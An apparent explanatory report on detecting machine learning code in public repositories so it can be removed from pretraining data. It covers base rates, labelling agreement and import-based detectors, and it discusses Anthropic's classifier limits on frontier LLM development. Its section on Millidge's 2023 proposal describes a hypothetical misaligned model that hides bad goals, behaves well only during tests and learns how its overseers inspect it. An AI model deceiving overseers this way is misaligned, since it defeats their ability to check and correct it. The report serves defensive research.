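# Detecting machine learning code in public repositories for exclusion from training data

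## Why remove machine learning code from training data, and what would the filter do?

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from its pretraining corpus, the text and code it learns from before any specialised training. Public code makes up a large part of many such corpora, and some of that code is itself machine learning code, written to build and train models. Some people who want to limit how well AI systems can do AI research propose leaving it out. A developer who took up the idea would need a filter, meaning a procedure that decides which items to leave out of the corpus. The filter would have to work across hundreds of millions of public repositories. (A repository is a project's files and their history, on a site such as GitHub.)

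### The reason for the filter

AI companies now use their own models for much of their research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). "Leading" meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, with people still supervising. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which a model helps build a successor that is better at building models, and each round goes faster than the last. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the newspaper that the process speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, was less worried. He said that people have for years used each generation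 of models to help write the code for the next, and that attempts to have models improve other models had brought minor gains without big creative leaps.

A filter would act on this loop at its earliest point. A model that has read little machine learning code should be bad at writing it, and a model that is bad at writing it should be a poor AI researcher. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gives the first step some support. It reports that models pretrained without text on biological threats lacked that knowledge and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. The second step is less certain, because research also takes mathematics, judgement and a reading of the literature, which a filter on code would not affect. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could also still use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt, and the manual for any popular machine learning library is easy to find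 online.

So far developers have preferred restrictions that apply after a model is trained. In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before any new advanced model may help to build its successors, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Its general-release model Claude Fable 5 also runs with classifiers that intervene when a user asks for help with frontier model development. In the system card, which describes the model and its tests, Anthropic gives pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and the design of machine learning chips as examples. At first these limits were invisible to users. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the original wording copied on software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026). After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic made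 the limits visible but kept them, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that a classifier of this kind leaves the knowledge in the model, where a determined attacker may get at it, while a pretraining filter keeps it out. The paper also describes the filter's drawback, which is that it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A company that wanted its own engineers, but not the public, to have a good AI research assistant would have to pay for two training runs. That probably explains much of the preference for classifiers.

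### The 2023 proposal

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued for removing this sort of material in *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset*, which he published on his blog on 28 May 2023 and cross-posted to the forum LessWrong as *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*. He was concerned about what a model knows about itself and about the people who check it, and hardly discussed its research ability.

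Suppose training has produced a model that has bad goals of its own and behaves well only during tests. To deceive its overseers, the model must have learned that it is in training, how training changes it, what its overseers want to see, and how to tell a test from real use. If the overseers can inspect its internals, it must also have learned roughly how their methods work. Millidge argued that a model could piece this information together from most of the internet, but almost certainly not from a small or irrelevant body of data. Developers should therefore delete the documents that contain it.

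He had prose documents in mind. His "sledgehammer" version removes LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and similar sites, and the machine learning papers on the preprint server arXiv. He mentions code only in passing, in one of the four objections he answers.

That objection concerns general ability. Training on code seems to help models reason, and good technical papers might do the same, so deleting them could make the model worse at everything. Millidge said he would be surprised by such a loss, at least from removing the forums, which contain very little text compared with a training corpus. He would mostly accept the loss if it happened. In case it was too large to accept, he suggested training on plausible but subtly wrong text about alignment, which might also mislead a misaligned model. The objection is stronger against a filter on code, because that filter would delete the kind of material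 that seems to help reasoning.

Another objection, from people who hope to use AI systems for safety research, is that a model that has read none of that research will make a poor assistant. Millidge proposed pretraining a model without the material, testing it, and, only if it passes, training it on the missing research while closely monitoring it. He would withhold some things, such as the exact tests, even then. The same plan would work for code if the developer keeps the code that the filter removes.

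He was most dismissive of the complaint that good data is too scarce to throw away. He replied that the forums are a tiny share of a corpus of trillions of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), and that developers already discard good material for copyright reasons. We can't extend this reply to machine learning code until somebody measures whether it is an equally small share.

The last objection was that some documents will slip through and a very capable model will infer the rest. Millidge replied that nobody knows this, that trying would take little effort, and that removing the two forums and arXiv's machine learning categories would probably catch about 80% of the offending material. This reply fails for code, because machine learning code is scattered across repositories whose owners need not label it, while arXiv keeps its papers in one place under subject labels. One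 reader of the forum post thought removing whole sites was too crude and suggested having GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, search the data for narrow topics instead. Millidge agreed that a more targeted version was possible. A developer filtering code must start with this kind of search, because the cruder method isn't available.

### Whether anyone has done it

No developer or researcher appears to have published an account of removing machine learning code from a pretraining corpus, but this is only weak evidence about what companies do in private. The system card for Claude Fable 5 mentions "deduplication and classification" among the methods Anthropic used to clean its training data, but does not list what the classifiers detect. Such vagueness is common. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers' model documentation often omits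 even the amount of data filtered.

Two experiments come close. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly, by removing discussion of AI from a corpus of web text. The blocklist removed any document that contained a term such as "transformer" or "LLM", or that paired a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, and technical machine learning terms were prominent among the most frequent triggers. The team aimed to catch all of 230 hand-labelled examples while removing less than a tenth of the data, and they considered the filter too blunt for production runs. They did not test whether filtering made the model worse at machine learning. Still, their result suggests that a word list broad enough to catch nearly everything about AI also removes a lot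 of other text.

The other experiment did remove a kind of code. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models from which they could delete knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language, and compared them with models trained on filtered data. The programming language stood in for specialised dangerous code. Both methods worked, with about 40 million tokens on each subject and 16 billion tokens of general data. But a programming language is about the easiest category of code to find, because the file extension usually identifies it. Machine learning code can't be identified that way, because it is mostly in Python, and so is a vast amount of unrelated code.

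### How public code enters the corpus, and where the filter would act

Infosys's code model Mify-Coder shows the usual filtering sequence. *State-of-the-Art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) reports that most of its code came from The Stack v2, a ready-made collection that draws on the Software Heritage archive of public source code. The collection first leaves out code under commercial licences and under copyleft licences, which require anyone who builds on the code to share the result on the same terms. Simple rules on file size and file type then remove binary files, automatically generated templates and malformed content. The pipeline also reduces the number of configuration files, which hold a program's settings.

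The team then sorted files by quality into high, medium and low buckets, using measures such as the ratio of comments to code and the amount of repeated text, and a learned classifier that scores how much a reader would learn from a file. They removed near-duplicates, checked that the code parses, and removed anything that overlapped with their planned benchmarks. They also ordered the files in each repository by dependency, so that the model is trained on each project's files in a sensible order, and dropped repositories with only one file.

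A topic filter fits most naturally beside the quality scores, where the pipeline already runs a classifier over every file and the filter would add one more score and cut-off. But by this stage, earlier steps may have removed useful evidence, such as a configuration file whose learning rate setting suggests that the project involves machine learning. Deduplication can also delete a project's training script because an identical copy survives in another project. A careful developer would therefore gather evidence on each whole repository before deleting anything.

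Machine learning code can also enter training data from outside repositories. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the software company JetBrains whose training mix went from 23% code in the first phase to 59% in the last. The code included permissively licensed files from public repositories, web pages containing code, and synthetic and derived material such as summaries of programs and translations between programming languages. A filter applied only to repositories would miss the web pages. Machine learning code would also get through in the summaries and translations if the developer made them before filtering. The JetBrains team went through its raw code three times during training, so a file that got past a filter there would have appeared three times.

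### Repository, file or passage

The developer first has to decide what the filter will delete. Suppose a small repository for an app that names plants from photographs has three files. The first is a web server that accepts a photo and returns a name. The second is a data loader, which reads photos from disk, resizes them to one size and supplies them in batches. The third is a training script, a program that fits a model's parameters to data. In this case, it trains a neural network to name the plants.

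If the filter classifies whole repositories, it removes all three files, even though one is an ordinary web server. The decision is easy because the project description, the list of required libraries and the training script all indicate machine learning. Conversely, the filter would probably classify a huge web application with one training script as a web application, and keep the script.

If the filter removes individual files, it deletes the training script and keeps the server, which is closer to what the developer wants. The data loader is harder to classify. Alone, it may only contain code that opens and resizes pictures, which thousands of photo tools also contain, but its purpose is obvious alongside the training script. A sensible compromise is to delete individual files but judge each one in the context of the files around it.

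A filter could also work on smaller units, such as passages. The web server probably has a few lines that load the finished network and run it on the photo, and the filter could remove those and keep the rest. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested an even smaller unit on medical text, and found that filtering single tokens removed as much medical ability as filtering whole documents while reducing other abilities less. Removing parts of a text may do more damage to code than to prose, though. A program with a function cut out still calls that function by name, and a model that trains on many such programs learns from broken examples. It may also learn to guess the missing code.

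### Precision, recall and base rate

Whatever the unit, three numbers describe how well the filter works. Suppose a corpus has ten files and four of them are machine learning code. The base rate, the share of the corpus that is machine learning code, is 40%. The filter flags five files: three of the four machine learning files, a physics simulation, and a statistics tool. Precision is the share of flagged files that are machine learning code, here three out of five, or 60%. If precision is low, the developer throws away useful code. Recall is the share of machine learning code that gets flagged, here three out of four, or 75%. If recall is low, the model still trains on much of the code that the filter was supposed to remove.

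Precision depends heavily on the base rate. In the example the filter wrongly flagged two of the six innocent files, a false alarm rate of one third. Give the same filter a thousand files of which only forty are machine learning code. It still catches three quarters of them, which makes thirty, but it also flags a third of the 960 others, which makes 320. Precision drops from 60% to about 9%, although the filter hasn't changed at all. In general, with recall *r*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*:

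precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

This affects how to read a study's accuracy figures, because researchers often test on samples with far more machine learning code than a real corpus would have. A much better filter, with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, has 99% precision on a test set that is half machine learning code. On a corpus that is 2% machine learning code, its precision falls to about 65%, so more than a third of what the developer deletes is not machine learning code.

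## What counts as machine learning code?

Calculating a filter's precision or recall requires first deciding which files count as machine learning code. Suppose a filter flags 100 files. Five belong to a machine learning framework (a library, such as PyTorch or JAX, for defining and training models) or train a large language model from scratch. Another 15 adapt an existing model to a new task, 10 run finished models, 25 do ordinary statistics, 30 belong to apps that send questions to a chatbot, and 15 are tutorials. The filter's precision is 100% if all of these count as machine learning code, but 20% if only code for building and adapting models does. The definition also affects recall, because it determines which unflagged files the filter should have caught.

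### A graded list

The table is ordered roughly from code that builds AI systems to code that uses or explains them. The last column is a rough judgement of how much each kind would help a model do AI research.

| Kind of code | Example | Use for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Framework internals | The part of PyTorch that works out how a small change in each parameter would affect a model's error | High |
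| Large-scale pretraining code | A program that splits a language model across a thousand graphics processors and trains it from scratch | High |
| Fine-tuning scripts | Fifty lines that download an open model and train it further on a firm's customer emails | Moderate to high |
| Inference code | A server that loads a finished model and answers users' questions | High for the engines, low for programs that merely use them |
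| Classical statistics with scikit-learn | A script that predicts house prices from floor area | Low |
| Applications that call a language model's interface | A shop's website that sends customers' questions to Claude and displays the replies | Very low |
| Tutorials | A notebook (a document mixing code, text and results) that teaches beginners to recognise handwritten digits | Depends on the subject |

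Framework internals and large-scale pretraining code clearly count as machine learning code. People trying to make training faster or more stable work on this code, so a filter that left it in the corpus would be pointless.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further on a smaller set of data. The code for fine-tuning a florist's chatbot can look much like the code for testing a new training method, and both can use the same library. A lot of AI research consists of small fine-tuning experiments, so a developer who is serious about limiting a model's ability to do AI research would probably have to remove fine-tuning scripts, including the florist's.

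Inference means running a trained model. Most programmers need only a few lines of code to load a model and use it, for example to label a photo, and reading those lines reveals very little about how models work. An inference engine is much more sophisticated because it packs requests from many users onto the same graphics processors. Researchers also use these engines to train language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, because the model first has to generate an enormous number of answers.

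Scikit-learn is a Python library for regression, clustering and other methods that mostly predate the current wave of AI. Biologists, economists and hospital analysts all use it. A broad filter would remove their scripts from the training data and probably make the model worse at data analysis. It would gain almost nothing in return, because code that fits a line to 500 house prices doesn't show how to train a language model. Removing applications that call a language model would achieve even less. A shop's website that calls one, for example, sends a message to another company's computer and displays the reply. It contains no model or training code.

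Tutorials are hard to place on the scale. The digit-recognition exercise is decades old and a standard one for students, but a tutorial that builds a small language model from scratch and explains each step may teach a model more than the sparsely commented code of a real project. It would make sense to sort tutorials by subject and treat each one like the code it explains.

Some important code isn't on the list because it never interacts with a model. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) divides machine learning work into nine stages, adapted from Microsoft. Training is the sixth, after collecting, cleaning and labelling the data and before deployment and monitoring. A program that removes duplicates from a few trillion words of web text is essential to pretraining, but it looks like any other program for processing large amounts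 of data. Like the plant app's data loader, it is recognisable only from the project around it, and a developer might reasonably decide to leave such code in the training data.

### Where researchers have drawn the line

Software engineers who study machine learning projects have also had to define them. In *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems*, Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) wanted to compare bugs in the machine learning parts of a program with bugs in the rest, so they looked for systems with at least one component that works by machine learning. Their example is a transcription service in which one component turns speech into text and others handle accounts, payments and storage. They point out that machine learning code is only a small part of even the speech component.

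The study excluded tutorials and collections of sample code. It also excluded wrappers, which extend a framework, and projects that used a framework only for testing or examples. One project was excluded because it used the Keras framework only to prepare data. These exclusions are sensible in a study of bugs in working products, but several are mistakes for a training data filter. For example, a wrapper that extends PyTorch may be the sort of code that an AI researcher writes.

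Openja and colleagues studied how developers test machine learning software. They searched GitHub for projects with labels such as "deep-learning" or "computer-vision", read through the 500 with the most stars, and discarded 362. They describe the discarded projects as toolkits, frameworks, documentation, or projects in which they could find no model. Some may instead have been discarded because the same step also required at least five test files, a year of activity and a published release. After a further check on the language of the tests, they were left with 11 projects.

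One of the 11 is paperless-ng, which indexes scanned documents and uses machine learning to tag them. Another is Apollo, a self-driving platform that contains 28 models but is mostly C and C++ code. The list also includes MMF, which the paper's table describes as a modular framework built on PyTorch, although the team meant to exclude frameworks.

This selection is nearly the opposite of what someone who wants to limit AI research needs. A classifier trained on it would tend to keep the frameworks in the training data and delete the document organiser. It could be highly accurate by the study's standard and still be useless as a filter. Anyone who borrows an accuracy figure from this literature needs to check first whether the researchers counted frameworks or applications like the document organiser as machine learning code.

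### How far people agree

People may apply the same written definition differently. Three specialists on Morovati's team independently labelled 45 repositories as machine learning systems or not. Although they appear to have already had their list of exclusions, their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was about 33%. After they discussed the conflicts and labelled the same 45 again, kappa was 89.9%. When they went on to label all 300 repositories in their sample, it was 87.7%.

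Kappa measures how much better the labellers agree than they would by luck:

κ = (*P* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*)

Here *P* is the observed agreement, which is the share of all possible pairs of labellers, counted across every item, who gave the same label. *Pₑ* is the agreement expected if the labellers assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 100% means perfect agreement, and 0% means agreement no better than chance. Morovati and colleagues treat anything above 81% as almost perfect.

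Correcting for chance makes a big difference when one label is rare. The team accepted only 40 of the 300 repositories, or about 13%. If the labellers had also said "yes" at that rate in the first round, two of them would have agreed on about 77% of repositories by chance, mostly because both said "no". A kappa of 33% would then correspond to actual agreement on about 85% of repositories.

But most of that agreement is about repositories that neither labeller would remove. On the same assumptions, if we treat one labeller's decisions as the filter and score them against a second labeller's, the filter's precision and recall are both only about 42%. After the discussion, both are about 91%.

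A filter's measured accuracy therefore depends on who labelled the test set, and a filter can score badly just because its makers and testers define the category differently. The improvement after discussion is encouraging, though the 89.9% is somewhat inflated because the team had just discussed those repositories. The 87.7% is better evidence because most of the 300 repositories were new to them. It still shows only that three colleagues learned to share one definition, and another team could have the same discussion and settle on a different one.

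For a filter, I would expect fewer disputes if labellers chose a grade from the list above instead of answering yes or no.

 A developer could then decide later which grades to delete, and recalculate precision and recall for each choice without labelling anything again.

### How the count moves with the definition

Estimates of how much machine learning code exists vary just as widely. Openja and colleagues searched by labels and keywords and found 29,972 repositories, while Morovati and colleagues searched for programs that load one of three frameworks and found nearly 448,000. Part of the gap comes from GitHub's search tool, which returns at most 1,000 results per query. Morovati's team got around this limit by splitting their search into many small ones.

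GitHub's own count, in its annual report *Octoverse* (2025), is larger again, at 4.3 million AI projects out of 630 million projects in total, or about 0.7%. Its narrower count is just over 1.1 million public repositories that use a language model SDK, a software kit for connecting to a model. @IT's Japanese summary of the report, *「Pythonを抜いた」 いま最も使用されている言語とは GitHubの年次調査「Octoverse 2025」*, describes these kits as the official libraries of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The summary puts the number of public repositories at 395 million, so about 0.3% of them use such a kit.

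The narrower figure mostly counts the wrong projects for this purpose, because a program that loads one of these kits is usually an application that calls someone else's model. If all 1.1 million are among GitHub's 4.3 million AI projects, leaving such applications out of the definition shrinks the category by about a quarter. That share is probably growing, since developers created 693,867 of the 1.1 million, around three fifths, in the 12 months that the report covers.

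GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) came out on 28 October 2026. The summary in @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* gives no new total for repositories or AI projects. It reports a new analysis in which GitHub sampled public repositories created from 2022 to 2026, sorted them by industry, and checked how many mention AI. At least 40% did in mining, agriculture, health care and administrative services, compared with about 25% in construction.

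Very few of these can be AI research projects. A farm management program may mention AI because it includes a chatbot, or because its author wanted it to sound modern. Developers also now use AI to write a lot of ordinary software. By September 2026, AI agents had opened more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) on GitHub, and some repositories contain instruction files for those agents. A filter that treated a mention of AI as evidence of machine learning code would therefore exclude a lot of unrelated software, such as programs for managing farms and hospital beds.

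### Claude Fable 5 and "frontier LLM development"

Anthropic had to draw a similar line for requests to a model in June 2026, when it restricted Claude Fable 5's help with "frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model). Its examples, such as pretraining pipelines, belong near the top of the graded list and did not include applications or classical statistics.

Anthropic's reasons, in the original wording that Willison copied, were that recent models can speed up their own development and that some users would ignore a prohibition. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. A technical restriction would also stop the people most willing to break those terms.

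Anthropic's estimate that its restrictions would affect 0.03% of traffic shows how narrow it meant the category to be. It expected that traffic to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. AI projects make up a share of all GitHub projects more than 20 times as large as that 0.03%. The ratio means little in itself because requests and repositories are very different things to count, but a narrow definition clearly produces a much smaller target. The 0.03% is an estimate of how often the restrictions would act, not how accurately, and they could act on the wrong requests.

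An obvious objection to the category is that code doesn't reliably show scale. "Frontier" describes the size and ability of the model someone is building. A student training a small model on two machines and a company training a huge one on two thousand can run the same program, with a different number in the command that starts it. Their requests for help with a bug in the part that spreads work across machines may also be identical. Other clues in the conversation can help the classifier tell them apart, but sometimes those clues won't be enough.

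While the restrictions were hidden, users would not have known when the classifier was wrong, and without their reports of false alarms it would have been harder to improve. Anthropic planned to weaken Claude's help by altering the prompt, by adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran (with "steering vectors"), or by making small changes to its parameters. By contrast, users received a notice when Fable's restrictions on biology and cybersecurity applied. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from the newsletter Interconnects, described these visible restrictions as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's views, and the hidden ones as the damaging part of the story.

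*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic dropped the hidden form within 48 hours, and the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records the revision on 11 June. Since then, flagged requests have gone to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The change did not make frontier development easier to recognise.

Public figures don't show how well the classifier works. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says that Fable's safeguards take effect in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure combines AI development with biology and cybersecurity. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, mentions safeguards in areas "such as biology and cybersecurity" but not AI development. Those two areas are only examples, so the omission is weak evidence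 that Anthropic dropped the restriction.

Filtering training data would be harder in one respect than flagging requests to Claude, because people who ask for help often explain what they are trying to do, while a file in a repository may contain no explanation. The filter's mistakes would also last longer. Anthropic could change its treatment of flagged requests in two days, but a developer who deletes the wrong code before pretraining can't fully undo the mistake without more training.

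## How much do imports and dependency lists reveal?

A Python program has to name the libraries it loads, even if nothing in the file explains its purpose. The line that loads a library is an import, and the simplest filter looks for imports of known machine learning frameworks. This filter is a heuristic, meaning a hand-written detection rule. It takes little enough computation to run on every Python file in a corpus, and it can detect PyTorch almost perfectly. But many programs that use PyTorch are not useful for AI research, and imports alone are a poor way to identify them.

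### A simple detector

The simplest detector searches each file for the text "import torch", the statement that loads PyTorch. This search also matches that text in comments and printed messages, and it misses "from torch import nn", which loads part of the same library. A better detector parses the file into a syntax tree, which labels each statement by type, such as import, assignment or function call. It can then collect the real imports and ignore matching text elsewhere in the file.

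Next, the detector has to resolve aliases, because Python lets programmers rename what they import. After "import numpy as np", for example, "np" stands for NumPy, a library for numerical work. The detector keeps a table that maps each alias to its full name, and compares the start of each full name with a list of frameworks.

It also reads dependency files such as requirements.txt, in which a project lists the libraries that a user must install. Installation names can differ from import names (people install "scikit-learn" but import "sklearn"), so the detector needs a second table to match them. Finally, it adds up the evidence from the whole repository:

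```
FRAMEWORKS = torch, tensorflow, keras, jax

scan(file):
    tree = parse(file)
    for each import in tree:
        skip it if it loads one of the project's own files
        alias[short name] = full name
        if full name starts with a framework: imported = yes
    for each function call in tree:
        replace the short name with the full name from alias
        if full name starts with a framework: called = yes

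score(repository):
    1 point  if a dependency file lists a framework
    1 point  if any file has imported = yes
    2 points if any file has called = yes
```

Here is a shortened training script for the app that names plants from photographs:

```
import os
import numpy as np
import torch.nn as nn
from torch.optim import AdamW as Opt
from loader import PlantPhotos

photos = PlantPhotos(os.environ["PHOTO_DIR"])
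model = nn.Linear(2048, 40)
optimiser = Opt(model.parameters(), lr=0.001)
```

The detector gets the following from its five imports:

| Short name | Full name | On the list? | Call in the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| os | os | No | Irrelevant |
| np | numpy | No | None |
| nn | torch.nn | Yes | nn.Linear(...) |
| Opt | torch.optim.AdamW | Yes | Opt(...) |
| PlantPhotos | loader.PlantPhotos | Skipped, the project's own file | Irrelevant |

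If requirements.txt also lists PyTorch, the repository scores four points, the maximum. The point values are arbitrary, and a developer would have to tune them on repositories that people had labelled. Tuning won't fix everything, though. The app's web server also uses PyTorch to load and run the trained network, so a repository containing only the server would score four points too.

Dependency files can also be unreliable. Some programmers forget to list a library. Others include an automatically generated list of everything installed on their computer, so PyTorch can appear because an unrelated tool needed it. Ren, Ye and colleagues therefore used both kinds of evidence to build NNBoM, a database of 55,997 PyTorch repositories described in *Demystifying the Evolution of Neural Networks with BOM Analysis* (2025). They started from the dependency files, which often give version numbers,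 and added any outside library that appeared only in an import.

To recognise a project's own files, they checked whether the imported name matched a folder in the project. This works for projects that use PyTorch but fails for PyTorch itself, which keeps its Python code in a folder called "torch". A filter that copied the check would treat PyTorch's imports of "torch" as local and skip them, so it could miss the framework internals, which are at the top of the graded list. There are few important frameworks, so a developer can list their repositories by hand.

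### Requiring a call as well as an import

Programs often contain unused imports, perhaps left over from an earlier version or copied from another project. To account for this, El aoun, Tidjon and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Library Usage and Dependency in Deep Learning Frameworks*, required a project to import a deep learning library, under its own name or a popular alias, and to call that library at least once.

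This rule is sensible, but the paper doesn't show how much it helps. The team started with 18,122 popular deep learning projects and had 3,143 left after removing inactive ones and those with three or fewer contributors. They report the same number, 3,143, as passing the import-and-call test, so either every project passed or the paper leaves out a count. The abstract gives a third number, 1,484. Deep learning projects are also a poor test of the rule, because nearly all of them should pass.

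The rule also needs a small extension for PyTorch. Programmers usually define a network as a class, a template for objects, that inherits from PyTorch's basic template, "torch.nn.Module". Inheriting isn't a call, so a strict reading of the rule could miss a file that only defines such classes. Ren and colleagues found these classes by starting with the basic template and repeatedly adding every class that inherits from one already on the list, until the list stopped growing. They counted 3.1 million such classes, typically about 50 lines long. For a filter, a class of this kind is better evidence than a bare import, since somebody who writes one is usually building part of a neural network.

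Morovati and colleagues rejected a project because it used Keras only to prepare data. Neither condition excludes that project, since it both imports and calls Keras. To exclude it, a filter would have to consider which functions the program calls.

### How accurately can a program find dependencies?

The most useful accuracy figures here seem to come from Modelselect, a system that recommends AI models to people who write research software. Joonbakhsh, Rostami and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence-Driven Decision Support for AI Model Selection in Research Software Engineering*, built it partly by collecting the libraries that 4,610 AI repositories use. To save time, the system uses heuristics instead of parsing every file. Two researchers listed the libraries by hand for a random tenth of the data. Compared with their lists, Modelselect had 82% precision and 96% recall.

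These figures measure how well Modelselect finds dependencies, not how accurately it would filter machine learning code. The repositories were all AI-related, so the test included no ordinary software that the system could wrongly flag. Each item in the test was a library, and missing a library for formatting dates counted as much as missing PyTorch. If the system correctly listed all ten libraries in a physics simulation, it would score 100% on both measures without deciding whether the simulation is machine learning code.

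Proper parsing seems to do better even at this narrower task. Ren and colleagues checked 100 repositories by hand, 20 from each of five size groups, and found that their program correctly identified all 2,431 libraries and all 1,271 neural network classes. It missed two of 83 uses of pretrained models because the code it was analyzing takes the model's name from the user at run time. The two teams used different samples, so the comparison is rough, but Modelselect's errors probably come mostly from its shortcuts.

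Language models did much worse. On the Modelselect test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and the two combined each reached at most 28% precision and 34% recall. Newer models would probably do better, but there is little reason to use one for a job that an ordinary parser does almost perfectly.

Another possible source of evidence is an AI bill of materials, which lists the components of an AI system. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) describes how governments began to require bills of materials for software after security scares. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, added fields for AI models and datasets in 2023 and 2024. A filter can easily identify a repository that contains one of these documents with the model fields filled in, but most hobby and research projects probably don't include one.

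Tools can now write the documents automatically, but their published accuracy figures don't help much either. In *AIGen*, Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026) tested their tool on eight machine learning projects after adding tracking software to the training scripts. They rated 59% of the 124 fields it filled in as perfect and another 32% as good. Like the NNBoM check, this test measures how well a tool describes a project already known to be machine learning.

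### Choosing the list of frameworks

The detector finds only code that uses the libraries on its list, so the list in effect defines machine learning code. Morovati and colleagues used TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch. *Studying Logging Practice in Machine Learning-based Applications* (2023) describes a search for imports of those three libraries plus Theano, MXNet, Caffe and scikit-learn. If the list includes scikit-learn, a script that uses it to predict house prices from floor area counts as machine learning code.

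Neither list includes JAX, although it has more GitHub stars than MXNet or the once popular CNTK in Morovati's own comparison of frameworks. The omission does little harm to a study of bugs or logging, but a filter that left out JAX would let through a good deal of serious research code.

A developer could build a much longer list automatically. Joonbakhsh and colleagues found 2,001 libraries in their repositories and classified 772 of them as AI-related, 663 from their tags in the Python Package Index and 109 from their summaries and home pages. Compared with human labels, this classification had 86% precision and 84% recall. The paper also gives an F1 score of 93%, but F1 is an average of precision and recall and can't be higher than both, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong or calculated differently. In *Bridging the Language Gap* (2022), a search of package names and descriptions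 for eight phrases, such as "neural network", found 7,963 machine learning packages across many programming languages. The data was from January 2020, so today's total must be much larger.

A longer list catches more code but also brings in more libraries that have little to do with AI research. It would help to record a grade for each one, using the graded list from the previous section. A library for splitting a model across many machines would get a high grade, scikit-learn a low one, and LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models, an even lower one. PyTorch would need a middle grade, since everyone from students to frontier labs uses it.

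### What people found behind the imports

Morovati and colleagues' search for machine learning systems is the best-documented attempt to go from imports to a judgement about whole projects. They searched GitHub for Python files that import one of their three frameworks, and then removed repositories in stages:

| Repositories left | TensorFlow | Keras | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that import the framework | 144,415 | 98,462 | 205,071 |
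| With at least 10 stars and 10 forks | 10,480 | 4,108 | 12,556 |
| Active in the past year | 4,393 | 2,989 | 7,171 |
| With at least 100 commits (saved changes) | 1,633 | 738 | 2,189 |
| With more than one collaborator | 1,445 | 661 | 1,950 |
| With words for defining, training or testing a model | 156 | 488 | 250 |
| Accepted, out of 100 inspected for each framework | 12 | 15 | 13 |

The first row adds up to 447,948, the total that Morovati and colleagues give for all repositories. That suggests they counted some projects twice, because programmers often combine these frameworks. El aoun and colleagues found Keras and TensorFlow together in 14% of the projects they studied.

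After the first four stages of removal, 4,057 repositories remained. Three of the researchers each inspected 30 of the busiest, ten for each framework, and agreed that only three were machine learning systems, so they also required repositories to contain words connected with defining, training or evaluating a model, such as "Sequential" and "fit" for Keras. This left 894 repositories. For each framework, they took the 100 with the most closed issues and pull requests, and they accepted 40 of these 300, or 13%.

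The added rule doesn't seem to have helped much. It removed 78% of the repositories, but the accepted share rose only from 10% to 13%, and the first sample had just 30 repositories, so the difference could easily be chance. The rule kept 74% of the Keras projects but only 11% of the TensorFlow ones and 13% of the PyTorch ones. A fixed list of words probably suits Keras better because Keras has a few standard commands for training, while PyTorch users often write the training loop themselves. If so, the rule removed a lot of PyTorch training code.

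An import-based filter would probably have a higher precision than the 13% this study suggests, because the tutorials and wrappers that the study excluded include many projects that a training data filter should catch. The study also rejected any project whose description was not in English. A Chinese repository for pretraining a large language model would therefore have counted as a mistake, even though the filter is meant to catch such projects.

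Suppose half of the 260 rejected repositories were of these kinds. The filter would then have been right about 170 of the 300, or 57%. The true share could be higher or lower, and someone would have to relabel the repositories to find out. We can't treat 13% as a minimum, because the 40 accepted projects include AirSim, a simulator for drones and cars that a developer with a narrow definition might want to keep in the training data.

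The sample is also very unusual. Requiring stars and forks alone removed 94% of the repositories, and the researchers inspected only the busiest of the rest. Busy projects tend to be big, and a big project may use PyTorch for one small feature. A student's three-file repository that imports PyTorch is more likely to be mainly for machine learning. Most repositories in a training corpus are probably closer to the student's, so imports may work better there than in this study, which didn't examine such repositories.

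### Topic tags and keywords

Many researchers start by searching GitHub for topic tags (labels that owners attach to their repositories) or for keywords in names and descriptions, rather than by checking imports. Searching this way is quick and requires no parsing. *Studying the Characteristics of AIOps Projects on GitHub* (2022) reports 87,276 repositories with at least one star and one fork from searches for just "machine learning" and "deep learning".

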